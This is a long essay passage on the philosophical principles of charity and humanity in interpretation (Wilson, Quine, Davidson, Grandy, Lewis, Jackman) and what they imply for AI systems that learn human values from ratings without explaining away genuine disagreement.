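# Charity in interpreting human instructions and the risk of explaining away disagreement

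## Misunderstanding, mistake or disagreement: the interpreter's problem

Under the principle of charity, an interpreter chooses the reading that makes the speaker right, or at least rational, as far as possible. Philosophers of language developed the principle in the twentieth century while asking how one person can understand another at all. Under a rival rule, the principle of humanity, the interpreter expects people to think as anyone in their position would, understandable mistakes included. The choice between these rules also arises for AI systems that learn what people want, because a person's words and choices will sometimes conflict with what the system has already inferred about them.

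Suppose an AI that drafts reports for a reviewer has estimated from her past ratings that she prefers short ones. It gives her a two-page and a nine-page version of the same report, and she marks the short one as worse. Her rating has at least four possible explanations. She may use "worse" to mean something like "further from ready to send", in which case the rating doesn't show which version she likes more. She may believe that the short version leaves out a sales figure that is actually in a footnote on page two. She may have pressed the wrong button. Or she may value completeness more than the AI supposed.

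If she uses the word in her own way, the AI should correct its understanding of what she means by it. If she missed the footnote, it should move the figure to where she will see it. If she hit the wrong button, it learns little except that she sometimes does. The AI has to change its estimate of her values only if she values completeness more than it had estimated. An AI that is confident in its estimate will therefore always find some way to keep it, by settling on one of the other three explanations.

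The interpreter is the person or AI that assigns meanings, beliefs and wants to someone based on their words and behaviour. An error is a statement or choice that fails by the person's own standards. The reviewer, for example, would take her mark back if she were shown the footnote or the button she pressed. Dissent is a statement or choice that expresses a belief or value which the person actually holds and which the interpreter, or other people, do not share. If the reviewer uses "worse" in an unusual sense, she is neither making an error nor dissenting, because she has said what she meant and the AI has misunderstood her. Explaining away means accounting for a conflicting statement or choice in a way that leaves the interpreter's prior view unchanged.

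Explaining away a person's choice is a fault only when the explanation is wrong. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) imagines Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can holds tuna. If an AI already has good evidence that Ben hates anchovies, that evidence favours a mistake, and an AI that ignored it would supply him with food he hates. But the inference is only as good as the earlier evidence. If the AI had concluded that Ben hates anchovies because he once put a can back, the new choice would deserve about as much weight as the old one.

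### Two unknowns behind every word and choice

The AI cannot tell which reading is right by looking more closely at the mark itself. The American philosopher Donald Davidson explains why in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), a posthumous volume of essays. Whether a person holds a sentence true depends on what the sentence means to her and on what she believes about the world, but the interpreter observes only whether she holds it true. The interpreter could work out her belief from her meaning, or her meaning from her belief, but starts out knowing neither. Choices pose the same problem, because they depend both on how much a person values the possible outcomes and on how likely she thinks they are.

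Different combinations of belief and value can lead a reviewer to the same judgment. Suppose she loses one unit of value in time by reading the longer version, would lose *v* units if the sales figure were missing from the short one, and gives probability *p* to its being missing. She will mark the short version as worse whenever *p* × *v* is greater than 1. The product is 1.8 both when *p* = 0.9 and *v* = 2 and when *p* = 0.1 and *v* = 18. A reviewer who cares moderately about the figure and is nearly sure it is missing therefore makes the same choice as one who thinks it is probably there but cares about it much more.

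When only choices need explaining, an interpreter can separate a person's beliefs from her values by a method Davidson took from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. The interpreter offers her two bets on a coin, one that wins a prize if it lands heads and one that wins the same prize if it lands tails. If she wants the prize, doesn't otherwise care how the coin lands, and doesn't mind which bet she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely, however much the prize is worth to her. The interpreter can then use this even chance to measure her values, because an outcome she ranks level with an even chance of two others lies halfway between them in value. Once her values have numbers, the interpreter can work out her degrees of belief from her bets on other events.

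The method works only if her choices form a rational pattern, so the interpreter has to assume that they do. It also requires that she understand the bets as the interpreter does. Davidson noted that experimenters usually describe the options in words and assume that the words mean the same to the subject. The reviewer's mark is both a word and a choice, so the AI has to find out what she means, what she believes and what she wants. Davidson hoped to work out all three from a person's preferences for one sentence being true rather than another, but he still had to assume that the person's attitudes fit together roughly as a rational person's would.

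### Interpreting from scratch

We rarely notice most of this in ordinary life because it is so familiar, so philosophers imagine an interpreter with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of the speaker's mind. W. V. Quine, Davidson's teacher, imagined a field linguist among people whose language she does not know at all, and called her task radical translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the steps she takes. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess, because that is what she would have said herself. She tests the guess by pointing at a rabbit of another colour and asking "Gavagai?", and he assents. When she asks again in front of an owl, he dissents.

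Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear still on its owner, so "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" passes every test that "Lo, a rabbit" passes. In *Word and Object* (1960) Quine remarked that a linguist who settles on whole rabbits takes for granted that the man is "enough like us" to have a short word for rabbits and none for their parts. Her observations do not establish this likeness.

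Davidson's variant, radical interpretation, means working out a person's meanings, beliefs and wants from scratch. His interpreter looks for the conditions under which the speaker's sentences are true. She notices that a man holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him, and proposes that the sentence is true if and only if it is raining. Even this requires her to suppose that he believes it is raining when it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* quotes his description of her evidence as a "vector of two forces", meaning and belief. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas report in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that his remedy is to hold one steady while examining the other. The principle of charity does this by holding belief steady.

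Davidson insisted that interpretation is "domestic as well as foreign". We interpret colleagues too, only with more and better information. An English speaker who calls emeralds blue may mean green by "blue" and correctly believe that emeralds are green, or she may mean what everyone else means and have a false belief about emeralds. Davidson thought that either interpretation would do as long as the interpreter kept to it, much as either Fahrenheit or centigrade will do for temperature. But the choice matters for an AI that acts on its interpretation, because the two can call for different actions. If a reviewer calls something worse because she has missed a footnote, someone needs to show it to her, which isn't necessary if she is just using "worse" in her own way.

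More evidence does rule out some interpretations. Davidson gives the case of a learner who says "That's a cow" in front of a bull. Nobody can tell from that sentence alone whether she has misapplied the concept of a cow or correctly applied a broader concept that includes bulls. Her use of "That's an udder" offers a clue, because if she treats udders as a sign of cows, calling the bull a cow looks like an error. The equivalent test for the reviewer would be a short report with the sales figure in large type on the first page. If she still marks it as worse, the footnote cannot explain her rating.

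In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis asked how an interpreter who had all the facts about a man, Karl, as a physical system could work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Lewis's instruction to "solve for the rest". Davidson's interpreter sees only behaviour, as does an AI that sees only ratings. Even with the complete physical facts, Lewis still needed a set of principles, including charity, to get from those facts to a mind.

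### How an AI learns what people want

Value learning means inferring what people want or value from their choices, ratings, corrections and words. It appeals to designers because people find it very hard to write their values down as rules. De Font-Reaulx describes the goal as a match between two functions, the person's own valuation of every outcome she cares about and the AI's representation of that valuation. A person's behaviour reveals only part of her valuation. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, for instance, but has never had occasion to show it. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

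A reward function assigns each outcome a number for how much someone wants it, and the AI acts to collect as much reward as it can. A crude reward function for the reviewer might subtract one point for every page and add five for every required figure. The numbers show how much she wants each thing but not why. In De Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she does not want the flu, but an AI that sees her at the clinic may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. Similarly, a reviewer who asks for completeness only because an auditor demands it might seem to enjoy long reports.

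The evidence usually comes from preference comparisons. The system shows a person two outputs and asks which is better, and a learning procedure adjusts the reward function until it predicts her answers. In the standard version, she is more likely to choose the option with more reward but never certain to, so a single contrary answer shifts the estimate without overturning it. Developers then train the AI to produce outputs that score well. Chatbot developers do this on a large scale with a reward model, a network trained to predict many raters' comparisons.

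The standard formula has terms for the person's rewards and for how closely her choices follow them, but no separate term for what she believes. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) show in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that even a more refined version, which scores each step by how good it is for reaching the goal, can mistake a false belief for a goal. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid quickly. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, so she prefers a path that runs to the left edge. An AI that knows the true layout, and assumes that she knows it too, will infer that she wants the robot at the left edge. Their remedy adds to each path's score a separate estimate of what she expects to happen next, which lets the AI recover her goal even when that expectation is false. The proof assumes that she ranks the paths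 by the futures she imagines for them, so the guarantee covers false beliefs but not muddled reasoning.

Real raters' beliefs affect their comparisons. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of clips of a self-driving car, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, one group of 46 people watched the car drive well, a second group of 46 watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group of 46 watched nothing. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. But because the researchers had assigned the groups at random, the natural explanation is that the groups believed different things about the car. An AI that attributed every comparison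 to values would have concluded that the group that saw the crash valued caution more.

Slips are easier to handle. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) borrows a simple model of accidental mistakes, in which a rater's answer flips with a certain probability. If the reviewer presses the wrong button one time in twenty, the chance of three slips in a row is one in 8,000, so the AI should soon stop explaining repeated contrary marks as slips. Repetition is much weaker evidence against a false belief or an unusual use of a word. A reviewer who never reads footnotes will miss the figure every time, so her marks will be as consistent as if she valued completeness.

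Designers mostly settle the matter by assumption. According to *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), reward learning typically assumes that the human teacher chooses optimally, apart from random noise at most, though real input routinely falls short of this. Some methods flag answers that none of the robot's hypotheses can explain, and the paper's own method has the robot ask further questions. Asking is a good idea, but the answers also need interpreting. If the reviewer says "It's incomplete", she may have missed the footnote, or she may want the other seven pages. An AI that assumes she chooses well will record her oversight as a value, while an AI that expects ordinary human mistakes may dismiss a considered objection as a mistake.

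## The principle of charity: what is maximised, and by whose standards

An AI that assumes its reviewer chooses well is being charitable to her. But an interpreter who tries to read people as right must still decide what to count, whether statements, beliefs or the good sense of the whole person, and whose standard of "right" to use. The philosophers who shaped the principle of charity answered these questions differently, and their answers can lead to opposite readings of the same remark.

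### Wilson's count

The philosopher N. L. Wilson named the principle in 1959, in a paper on how names come to refer to things. Siantonas (2023) describes his example in a doctoral thesis. Charles makes five statements about someone he calls Caesar: that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was killed by assassins on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar), and was Boudica's husband. We understand the rest of Charles's vocabulary but know no Roman history, so we check his statements against every individual in the universe.

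Nobody fits all five of Charles's statements about "Caesar". Julius Caesar fits the first four, and Boudica's actual husband, Prasutagus, fits only the last. Wilson's rule is to choose the individual who makes the largest number of Charles's statements true, so Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage. Even the most charitable interpreter has to find Charles mistaken about something, and she uses the rule to decide which statement is false.

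On Wilson's principle, a name refers to whatever makes the most of a speaker's claims true, even if most of those claims are false. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, imagines a speaker with fifteen beliefs about "Aristotle". Seven are true of one man, and no more than six are true of anyone else. The name refers to the first man, although eight of the fifteen beliefs are false of him. How the speaker came by his beliefs doesn't matter either. Siantonas points out that Charles might have memorised eight sentences about Caesar as a boy, half of them false, and happened to forget three of the false ones. Wilson would still count four of the remaining five as true.

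The phrase "principle of charity" has a second use, for a courtesy in argument. Govier, in *Uncharitable Thoughts About Charity*, discusses a version from textbooks on reasoning, in which a critic should give the best possible interpretation of the material she is criticising. The critic may do this to be fair, or to avoid attacking an argument that its author can easily repair. *A New Approach to Charity* warns that this courtesy can conflict with being faithful to what the arguer said. Griffin, in *Charity Begins Much Earlier Than Supposed*, traced the term back to Wilson, correcting one writer's belief that it began with a 1973 textbook. But Wilson and his successors were asking how anyone understands another person's words in the first place, and a critic can understand an argument perfectly well without extending this courtesy to it.

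### Quine's maxim

Quine took up Wilson's principle in *Word and Object* and changed it. His maxim was that when someone asserts something startlingly false, the likely explanation is a hidden difference of language, because the speaker's "silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". He applied this mainly to logical words. Suppose a linguist translates a foreign word as "and", then finds that, on her translation, a whole community accepts "it is raining and it is cold" but won't accept "it is cold". She should conclude that the word doesn't mean "and".

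Siantonas compares this to David Hume's argument about miracles. Hume thought false testimony is always more likely than a real miracle, and that we should believe whichever is more likely. Quine's linguist likewise chooses between an unlikely error by everyone around her and a more likely error of her own.

Quine was comparing probabilities, so the result depends on the kind of error. Suppose the reviewer from the previous section says that a nine-page report is shorter than a two-page one. An AI might put the chance that she misjudged the length at one in 1,000, and the chance that she uses "shorter" to mean "quicker to read" at one in 50. A difference of language is then twenty times as likely as a mistake. Now suppose she says that the short report has no sales figure, when the figure is in a footnote. People often overlook footnotes and rarely use "no sales figure" in a special sense,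 so an ordinary mistake is the better explanation, and Quine's maxim gives the AI no reason to look for another.

As Jackman complains, Quine turned an account of what makes words refer to things into a rule of thumb for translators. But an interpreter who has to decide what a reviewer means needs a rule of thumb, and she can use Quine's to decide when to stop being charitable.

### Coherence and correspondence

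Davidson made the principle much stronger and applied it to everything a person says and believes. He later divided it into two principles. Under the principle of coherence, the interpreter assumes the speaker is largely rational, so that her beliefs mostly fit together and her actions mostly make sense given what she believes and wants. Under the principle of correspondence, the interpreter assumes the speaker's beliefs about her surroundings are largely true.

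The case for coherence starts from the fact that nobody can have just one belief. In an example from Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, a person who thinks there is a gun in the desk drawer must also think that guns fire bullets, that drawers open, that the desk is bigger than the drawer, and much else. If she lacked enough of these beliefs, we would have no reason to say that she was thinking about a gun. Preferences have to fit together too. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will keep paying a penny for each swap until her money runs out. A person can have some preferences like that, but the more of them we find, the less clear it is that she is pursuing anything at all.

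People can be "largely rational" and still make many reasoning errors. In a well-known experiment, people see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to turn over as few cards as possible to check whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on its back. The right choice is E and 4, because a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule, but many people choose E and 5.

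Some psychologists concluded from results like this that people are not rational. Ludwig replies that the experimenters could identify the mistake only by assuming that their subjects were making sensible attempts at a task they had mostly understood. He also suggests that some subjects may have understood the rule differently. When a card sharp says "If it has this mark on the back, it's an ace", we take him to imply that all the aces have the mark. A subject who heard the experimenters' rule this way would think it required a vowel behind every odd number, so she would have a good reason to turn over the 5. That doesn't explain why she leaves the 4 alone, which Ludwig attributes partly to inattention, so a single wrong answer can involve both a misunderstanding and a mistake.

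Davidson stated correspondence in three ways, which Ludwig separates:

- Other speakers largely agree with the interpreter, apart from ignorance and errors she can explain.
- The sentences a speaker holds true are, by and large, true.
- A speaker's beliefs are largely true, especially those that her surroundings prompt.

Ludwig prefers the version about beliefs because only that version lets the interpreter start working out what a speaker's sentences mean. Take the man who holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him. If his beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true, a belief that comes and goes with the rain is probably about the rain, though the interpreter still has to assume that one feature of the scene stands out as the obvious thing for him to have a belief about. If she knew only that he agrees with her about most things, she couldn't tell which of their shared beliefs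 he was expressing. Knowing only that the sentence is probably true would help little more, since countless things are true while it is raining.

The version about beliefs implies the other two. People whose beliefs are mostly true will mostly accept true sentences, and any two such people will mostly agree on the things they both have beliefs about. The converse does not hold, because two people can agree and both be wrong.

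### From maximising agreement to optimising it

In his 1973 paper on radical interpretation, Davidson told the interpreter to maximise agreement with the speaker, but a page later, as Siantonas notes, he wrote about optimising it instead. One of his two reasons for the change was that nobody can count beliefs. In Jackman's example, someone who believes that John has exactly three dogs is also committed to John's having more than one dog, more than two, fewer than four, and so on without end.

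The other reason is that some mistakes are much easier to understand than others. Suppose a woman standing well back from a window on a cloudy day sees water running down the glass and says "Es regnet". The water is condensation. An interpreter who maximised agreement would look for a meaning that makes her right, perhaps "there is water on the window". An interpreter who optimises agreement will conclude that she is mistaken, because anyone standing where she is might have thought the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "maximising agreement" a misleading description of Davidson's view, since his interpreter attributes a false belief whenever the evidence about the speaker makes that more reasonable than attributing a true one. This is close to the principle of humanity, which the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed as a replacement for charity. David Lewis's version of charity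 also resembles it.

After the change, the interpreter's own opinions were still the standard. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) allowed for "explicable error", which he explained as "differences of opinion". An interpreter who disagrees with a speaker thinks the speaker is wrong, so error and difference of opinion look the same to her. But if she counts every difference of opinion as an error, she has no separate category for dissent.

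An interpreter who optimises must also decide how much evidence she needs before she attributes a failure of reasoning. *A New Approach to Charity* describes a scale by Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett. At the weak end, she merely avoids assuming in advance that people are irrational, or avoids favouring that interpretation. In the middle, she calls people irrational only if she has an empirically supported account of what they are doing instead of reasoning well. At the strong end, she demands overwhelming evidence, or never calls them irrational at all. Thagard and Nisbett accepted everything up to the middle of the scale and rejected the rest, and they thought Davidson's principle "astoundingly strong". The middle of the scale looks about right for the reviewer's false beliefs too. An AI could reasonably conclude that the reviewer missed the footnote if a record showed that she never scrolled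 down to it, but not merely because that conclusion would let it keep its estimate of her values.

Davidson did sometimes let truth outweigh everything else. In 1975 he doubted that anyone had ever believed the earth was flat, because someone so wrong about it might not be thinking of the earth at all. Siantonas finds this hard to accept. Aristotle argued at length against people who thought the earth was flat, and named three of them, so it is more charitable to Aristotle to suppose that his opponents existed. The belief wasn't unreasonable before people had evidence against it, such as the different stars visible from distant places. An interpreter who tries to see people as reasonable will therefore accept that some believed in a flat earth, while one who tries to see them as right may not.

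### Three standards of being right

What a person says can be right by the standard of the interpreter's opinions, the facts, or her own goals. Suppose that late one afternoon the reviewer calls the short report "worse" than the long one. The AI is deciding whether she means that the short report is further from ready to send or that it is less useful to its readers. She and the AI have both been working from that morning's drafts, in which the short report was unfinished. The AI believes that short reports are more useful. So in the AI's opinion, she is right if she means readiness and wrong if she means usefulness.

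The facts are the other way round. A colleague finished the short report at lunchtime, and its readers turn out to need tables that only the long report contains. An interpreter who knew this and wanted the reviewer's statement to be true would take her to mean usefulness.

Which meaning is more likely depends on her goals. If she has to send one of the reports tonight, she has reason to mark down the one she thinks is unfinished. The AI should then take her to mean readiness, even though that makes her statement false. If she is choosing a format for next year's reports, the state of today's drafts hardly matters, so she probably means usefulness, whatever the AI thinks of short reports.

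No interpreter can use the facts themselves as the standard, because she has only her own view of them. Jackman says in a note that he treats truth and agreement as the same only because he assumes, for simplicity, that the interpreter sees the world accurately. If the question is whether a report is finished, the AI can test that assumption by opening the latest draft. It has no such check on how much the reviewer values brevity. It has only an estimate, and her remark is new evidence about whether that estimate is right. If the AI interprets her words to fit its estimate, it is using the estimate to dismiss evidence that the estimate is wrong.

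A person's goals are also the standard for identifying their errors, since an error is a failure by the person's own standards. Maximising coherence comes closest to applying this standard. Davidson's interpreter judges what is reasonable by her own standards, as Ludwig explains, but she adjusts for differences in the speaker's position and interests.

### Why Davidson thought charity was unavoidable

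In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson wrote that charity is "forced on us". Anyone who wants to understand other people has to "count them right in most matters". Ludwig sets out the argument behind this claim, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An interpreter working from scratch can observe which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances, but not the meanings and beliefs behind them.
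2. The interpreter can get from these observations to meanings and beliefs only by supposing that the speaker's beliefs about her surroundings are largely true.
3. Such observations are always enough for a correct interpretation, because language is a means of communication and people can communicate only through what others can observe.
4. The supposition is therefore correct for every speaker, and anyone who has a language is largely right about her surroundings.

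The third step is the hard one to establish. Ludwig compares it to Hume's problem about learning from experience. We expect the future to resemble the past because we assume that nature follows general laws. If we defend that assumption by pointing out that it has worked so far, we are relying on it again. Davidson's argument would be similarly circular if his evidence for the third step were that we understand one another, because on his account we could learn this only by already being charitable. He needs to establish the step from the nature of language alone.

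Ludwig doubts that the nature of language can establish so much. Language seems to qualify as a means of communication if people could interpret each other when they had mostly true beliefs, saw their surroundings in similar ways and spoke languages able to express much the same things. Davidson needs the far stronger claim that any possible speaker could, in any circumstances, correctly interpret any other from public evidence. Descartes imagined a person who reasons perfectly while a demon deceives her about everything around her. It isn't obvious why a community of such people couldn't communicate by relying on their shared false beliefs.

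We could still interpret other people if Davidson's argument failed. Ludwig points out that we know a lot about human psychology, and that the people we interpret have bodies and surroundings like ours. *A New Approach to Charity* likewise objects to treating friends and colleagues as if they were speakers of an unknown language. Understanding a close friend differs only in degree from understanding a child, a microbiologist or someone whose language we have never heard, but the difference can be large. An AI reading a reviewer's comments in English should find her words relatively easy to understand. It can't reason from having a body and an upbringing like hers, so it has to rely on what it has learned about people.

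Jackman points out that even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it shows only that a speaker's beliefs must be mostly true. Many interpretations could meet that condition, and the argument gives no reason to choose the one that makes the most beliefs true.

Davidson thought that a person needs a great many true beliefs before she can be wrong about anything in particular. If someone says there is milk in the fridge, we can take her to be wrong about the milk only if we suppose she knows what milk and fridges are. The AI already assumes the reviewer knows what a report is, what a page is and which version has nine pages. All four explanations of her original mark leave her right about thousands of other things, so Davidson's argument, sound or not, doesn't help the AI choose among them.

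### Rain, arthritis and the weight of a commitment

Some ordinary mistakes seem to be counterexamples to any rule that maximises truth, because such a rule would favour meanings that hardly anyone would accept. Jackman considers a man who feels drips from air conditioners as he walks down the street and says "It's raining". If his word "rain" covered the drips, more of his statements would be true. The philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only the joints. But if his word "arthritis" covered a wider group of complaints, which Jackman calls "tharthritis", all his beliefs about it could be true.

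Jackman replies that the critics count too few of the speaker's commitments and give them all the same weight. On his version of the principle, the interpreter maximises the truth of the speaker's commitments. These include everything the speaker would assent to if asked, even things he has never thought about, such as that his bed won't turn to oatmeal while he sleeps, and whatever follows from these. One commitment outweighs another if the speaker would keep it and give up the other on learning that one of the two was false. The interpreter also has to assign meanings to all the speaker's words together, because a meaning that makes one sentence true may make others false.

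The man in the street is also committed to the claim that rain doesn't come from air conditioners. If he looked up and saw where the drops were coming from, he would take back "It's raining" rather than change his idea of rain. Even if he has said it on thirty hot afternoons, those statements weigh less than this one commitment, so he means rain by "rain" and was wrong each time.

Burge's patient is committed to sharing a language with his doctors. If he hears a doctor say that calcium supplements promote arthritis, he comes to believe it, which makes sense only if he and the doctor mean the same thing by "arthritis". When a doctor tells him that nobody can have arthritis in the thigh, he concludes that he has said something false. As long as these commitments together outweigh his belief about his thigh, he means arthritis by the word and is mistaken. If he had told the doctor that he calls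 any ache of that kind arthritis, and had stuck to it, the interpreter would have good reason to think he meant something wider, and should attribute the conflict to a difference of language.

Jackman defends his version by arguing that people already interpret themselves this way. When someone finds that two of her commitments conflict, she keeps the one she holds more firmly. He thinks that understanding her means interpreting her as she would interpret herself if she knew what the interpreter knows. The interpreter supplies the facts, but the speaker's priorities determine which commitment she gives up. Jackman's version is therefore better than the others for telling a misunderstanding from a mistake, because the interpreter can test which it is by pointing out the conflict and seeing what the speaker gives up.

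The test won't always give a clear answer. Someone might keep A over B, B over C, and C over A, or might decide differently in different contexts. Jackman accepts that what that person means is then partly indeterminate. There may be several interpretations that no other improves on, rather than a single best one.

Jackman doesn't use the test to reinterpret people's past beliefs either. Someone who points at a salamander and says "That's a lizard" may be ready to correct herself as soon as she learns what it is, but until then she falsely believes that this particular salamander is a lizard. Likewise, a reviewer who would withdraw her mark on seeing the footnote did believe the figure was missing when she made the mark. Jackman adds that an atheist is not being charitable if she interprets people who hold "God exists" true as atheists like herself.

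## The principle of humanity: allowing for understandable mistakes

An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity expects a reviewer to miss a footnote now and then, because almost anyone would.

Grandy (1973) proposed the principle in *Reference, meaning, and belief* after asking what translation is for. As Siantonas explains, Grandy thought we translate people's words mainly to predict their behaviour. We infer their beliefs and desires from what they say, and infer from those what they will do. We have no direct access to another person's beliefs and desires, but we know how our own fit together. Grandy's rule is therefore to interpret others by analogy with ourselves, asking what we would think, say and do in their position.

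Siantonas illustrates this with a bridegroom who wants to dance with his bride but believes he will look clumsy. We expect him to dance anyway, because we would. Now suppose that, according to a translation, a man wants to dance with an abacus and believes that doing so will halve Leeds United's shots on goal. We can't predict what he will do, or even tell whether he wants Leeds to win. Grandy thought a translation was useless if it connected beliefs and desires in a way "too bizarre for us to make sense of". An interpreter should therefore reject such a translation even if it makes more of the speaker's sentences true.

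### The man with a martini

Grandy's best-known example is about Paul, who arrives at a party and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher". In Siantonas's telling, Paul is looking at a man who has a martini but isn't a philosopher. Another man with a martini, out of sight in the garden, is a philosopher. An interpreter who wants Paul's sentence to be true will take him to mean the man in the garden. Grandy thought this was clearly wrong. Paul is talking about the man in front of him, and is mistaken about him. In Paul's place we might easily mistake a stranger for a philosopher, but we wouldn't talk about a man we had never seen or heard of.

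The example is a better test if the man Paul is looking at is drinking water from a martini glass and the philosopher in the garden has the only real martini at the party. Paul's sentence is then wholly true of the man in the garden, while the man he is looking at has neither a martini nor a philosophy degree. We would still take Paul to mean the man he can see, since water in a martini glass looks like a martini. We would also correctly predict that if Paul wants to talk about philosophy, he will walk over to that man, and not to the garden as we would expect if we chose the reading that makes his sentence true.

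Grandy explained the case by a causal theory of belief, on which Paul can have beliefs about someone only if the two are causally connected. Paul doesn't need to have seen the man. If the host had told him on the phone about a philosopher who would be drinking a martini in the garden, that would be a connection, and Paul might mean the man in the garden after all.

The principle of humanity also differs from a rule of interpreting people as reasonable. Siantonas notes that if we would believe something unreasonable in another person's position, then under Grandy's principle we should attribute that belief to her. For example, many people expect tails after a coin has landed heads five times in a row, although the earlier tosses make no difference. An interpreter who follows Grandy will readily attribute that expectation to a gambler, while one looking for reasonable beliefs will resist doing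 so.

### Does the example count against Davidson?

Fitzgerald (2008), in *Charity and Humanity in the Philosophy of Language*, accepts Grandy's criticisms of the principle Grandy found in Quine, but argues that they don't count against Davidson's refined version. Davidson was already allowing for "intelligible error" in 1973, the year of Grandy's paper. Mistaking a stranger for a philosopher is a very intelligible error, so Davidson's interpreter can also conclude that Paul means the man in front of him.

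Siantonas doubts that the example counts even against Quine, who warned translators against attributing silly beliefs, not false ones in general. Paul's belief isn't silly. The example works best against a rule like Wilson's, which simply counts true statements.

Even an interpreter who maximises truth can get Paul right if she considers enough of his commitments. Jackman's version of charity gives most weight to the commitments a speaker would keep, so it matters that Paul is also committed to the claim that the man with a martini is the man he is looking at. If he learned that this man sells insurance, he would withdraw the claim about philosophy rather than claim he had meant someone in the garden.

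Jackman thinks charity didn't need to be weakened into the principle of humanity. Critics such as Alvin Goldman had pointed out that we often attribute false and even inconsistent beliefs to people, and that people may be psychologically unable to avoid them. Some defenders of charity responded by weakening it to something like Grandy's principle. Jackman replies that these critics misunderstood charity, which he thinks is meant only to determine what a speaker's words mean. If a hiker suddenly meets a bear, we can work out what he believes and wants by imagining ourselves in his place, but we still need charity to work out what the word "bear" means in his language.

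His division of labour helps an AI interpret the reviewer's mark. The AI can ask what a person in her position would have noticed on page two, and separately what she means by "worse". But her mark doesn't separate the two, so the AI still has to decide which one explains it.

Fitzgerald's reply removes most of the difference between Davidson and Grandy, but their interpreters still start from different presumptions. Davidson's interpreter presumes that people are right and attributes an error when she can explain it, while Grandy's presumes that people are right only where she would expect to be right herself. If most readers overlook footnotes, Grandy's interpreter expects, even before seeing the reviewer's mark, that the reviewer overlooked this one. The two interpreters will usually agree when they have plenty of evidence, but their starting presumptions can decide the answer when they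 have only one mark to go on.

### Karl and the life he has lived

David Lewis's interpreter, who knows all the physical facts about Karl and has to work out what is in his mind, also needs a starting point. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) defends Lewis's account against critics who he thinks have often attacked a caricature of it. Elliott divides the account's principles into principles of fit and principles of humanity.

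In a simplified version, a principle of fit represents Karl's mind by two functions. *P* gives a probability to each way the world might be, and *U* gives a number for how much he wants the world to be that way. If Karl has evidence *e* and is considering an action *a*, its expected value is the sum of

*P*(*w* | *a* and *e*) × *U*(*w*)

over every way *w* that the world might be. *P* and *U* fit Karl if, whatever evidence he received, he would choose an action with the highest expected value.

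The phrase "whatever evidence he received" makes this much more demanding than explaining a single choice. In the earlier example, two reviewers both mark the short report as worse. One is nearly sure that the sales figure is missing (0.9 × 2 = 1.8). The other thinks it is probably there but cares about it much more (0.1 × 18 = 1.8). For either of them, reading the longer report is a loss of 1. Now a colleague tells them that the figure is there, and both think he is three times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. The first reviewer's probability that the figure is missing falls to 0.75 and her expected loss to 1.5, so she still marks the short report as worse. The second reviewer's probability falls to about 0.036 and her expected loss to about 0.64, so she changes her mind. An interpreter who knew how both would respond to the colleague could tell them apart.

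But some absurd interpretations fit any behaviour. Suppose Karl eats soup and avoids mud. He may like soup, or he may crave mud and be certain that whatever looks, smells and tastes like soup is really mud, and that whatever seems to be mud is really soup. No evidence can shift a belief he holds with certainty, so both interpretations predict the same behaviour in every situation.

Lewis used the principles of humanity to choose between interpretations that fit equally well. They favour attitudes that we would find "reasonable for one who has lived the life that she has lived". Elliott describes three kinds of limits. The first kind limits basic desires, and Lewis's example of an unintelligible one was a craving for a saucer of mud. The second limits what a person finds plausible before she has any evidence. The third rules out contrived contents, such as a basic desire to live a long life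 unless one was born on a Monday, in which case to live for an even number of weeks. All of these are presumptions that evidence can overturn.

These principles mainly help an interpreter choose between interpretations that fit the evidence about equally well, so they give little reason to dismiss a surprising interpretation that the evidence supports. Suppose the reviewer kept preferring long reports after the AI had moved the figure to page one and confirmed each of her marks with her. Valuing completeness would then explain her behaviour better than an oversight or a slip would, and the AI couldn't reject that interpretation just because it finds a taste for long reports odd.

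Elliott argues against the idea that Lewis required people to be perfectly rational. Lewis thought the probability model described standards we would like to meet, but that meeting them would take enormous memory and calculation, so we take shortcuts. He required "near-enough" rationality, which leaves Karl room to forget things and overlook what follows from his beliefs. Lewis also considered more of a person's past than Grandy did in the party example, where the interpreter only needs to know where Paul is standing. A reviewer whose last employer hid bad results in footnotes may read every footnote, and an interpreter who knew this would be slower to conclude that she had missed the figure.

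### Mistakes in reasoning

Paul's mistake is about something he can see, so we can check it by asking the man what he is drinking. Mistakes in reasoning are harder to establish, because someone who seems to reason badly may have reasoned well about a different question.

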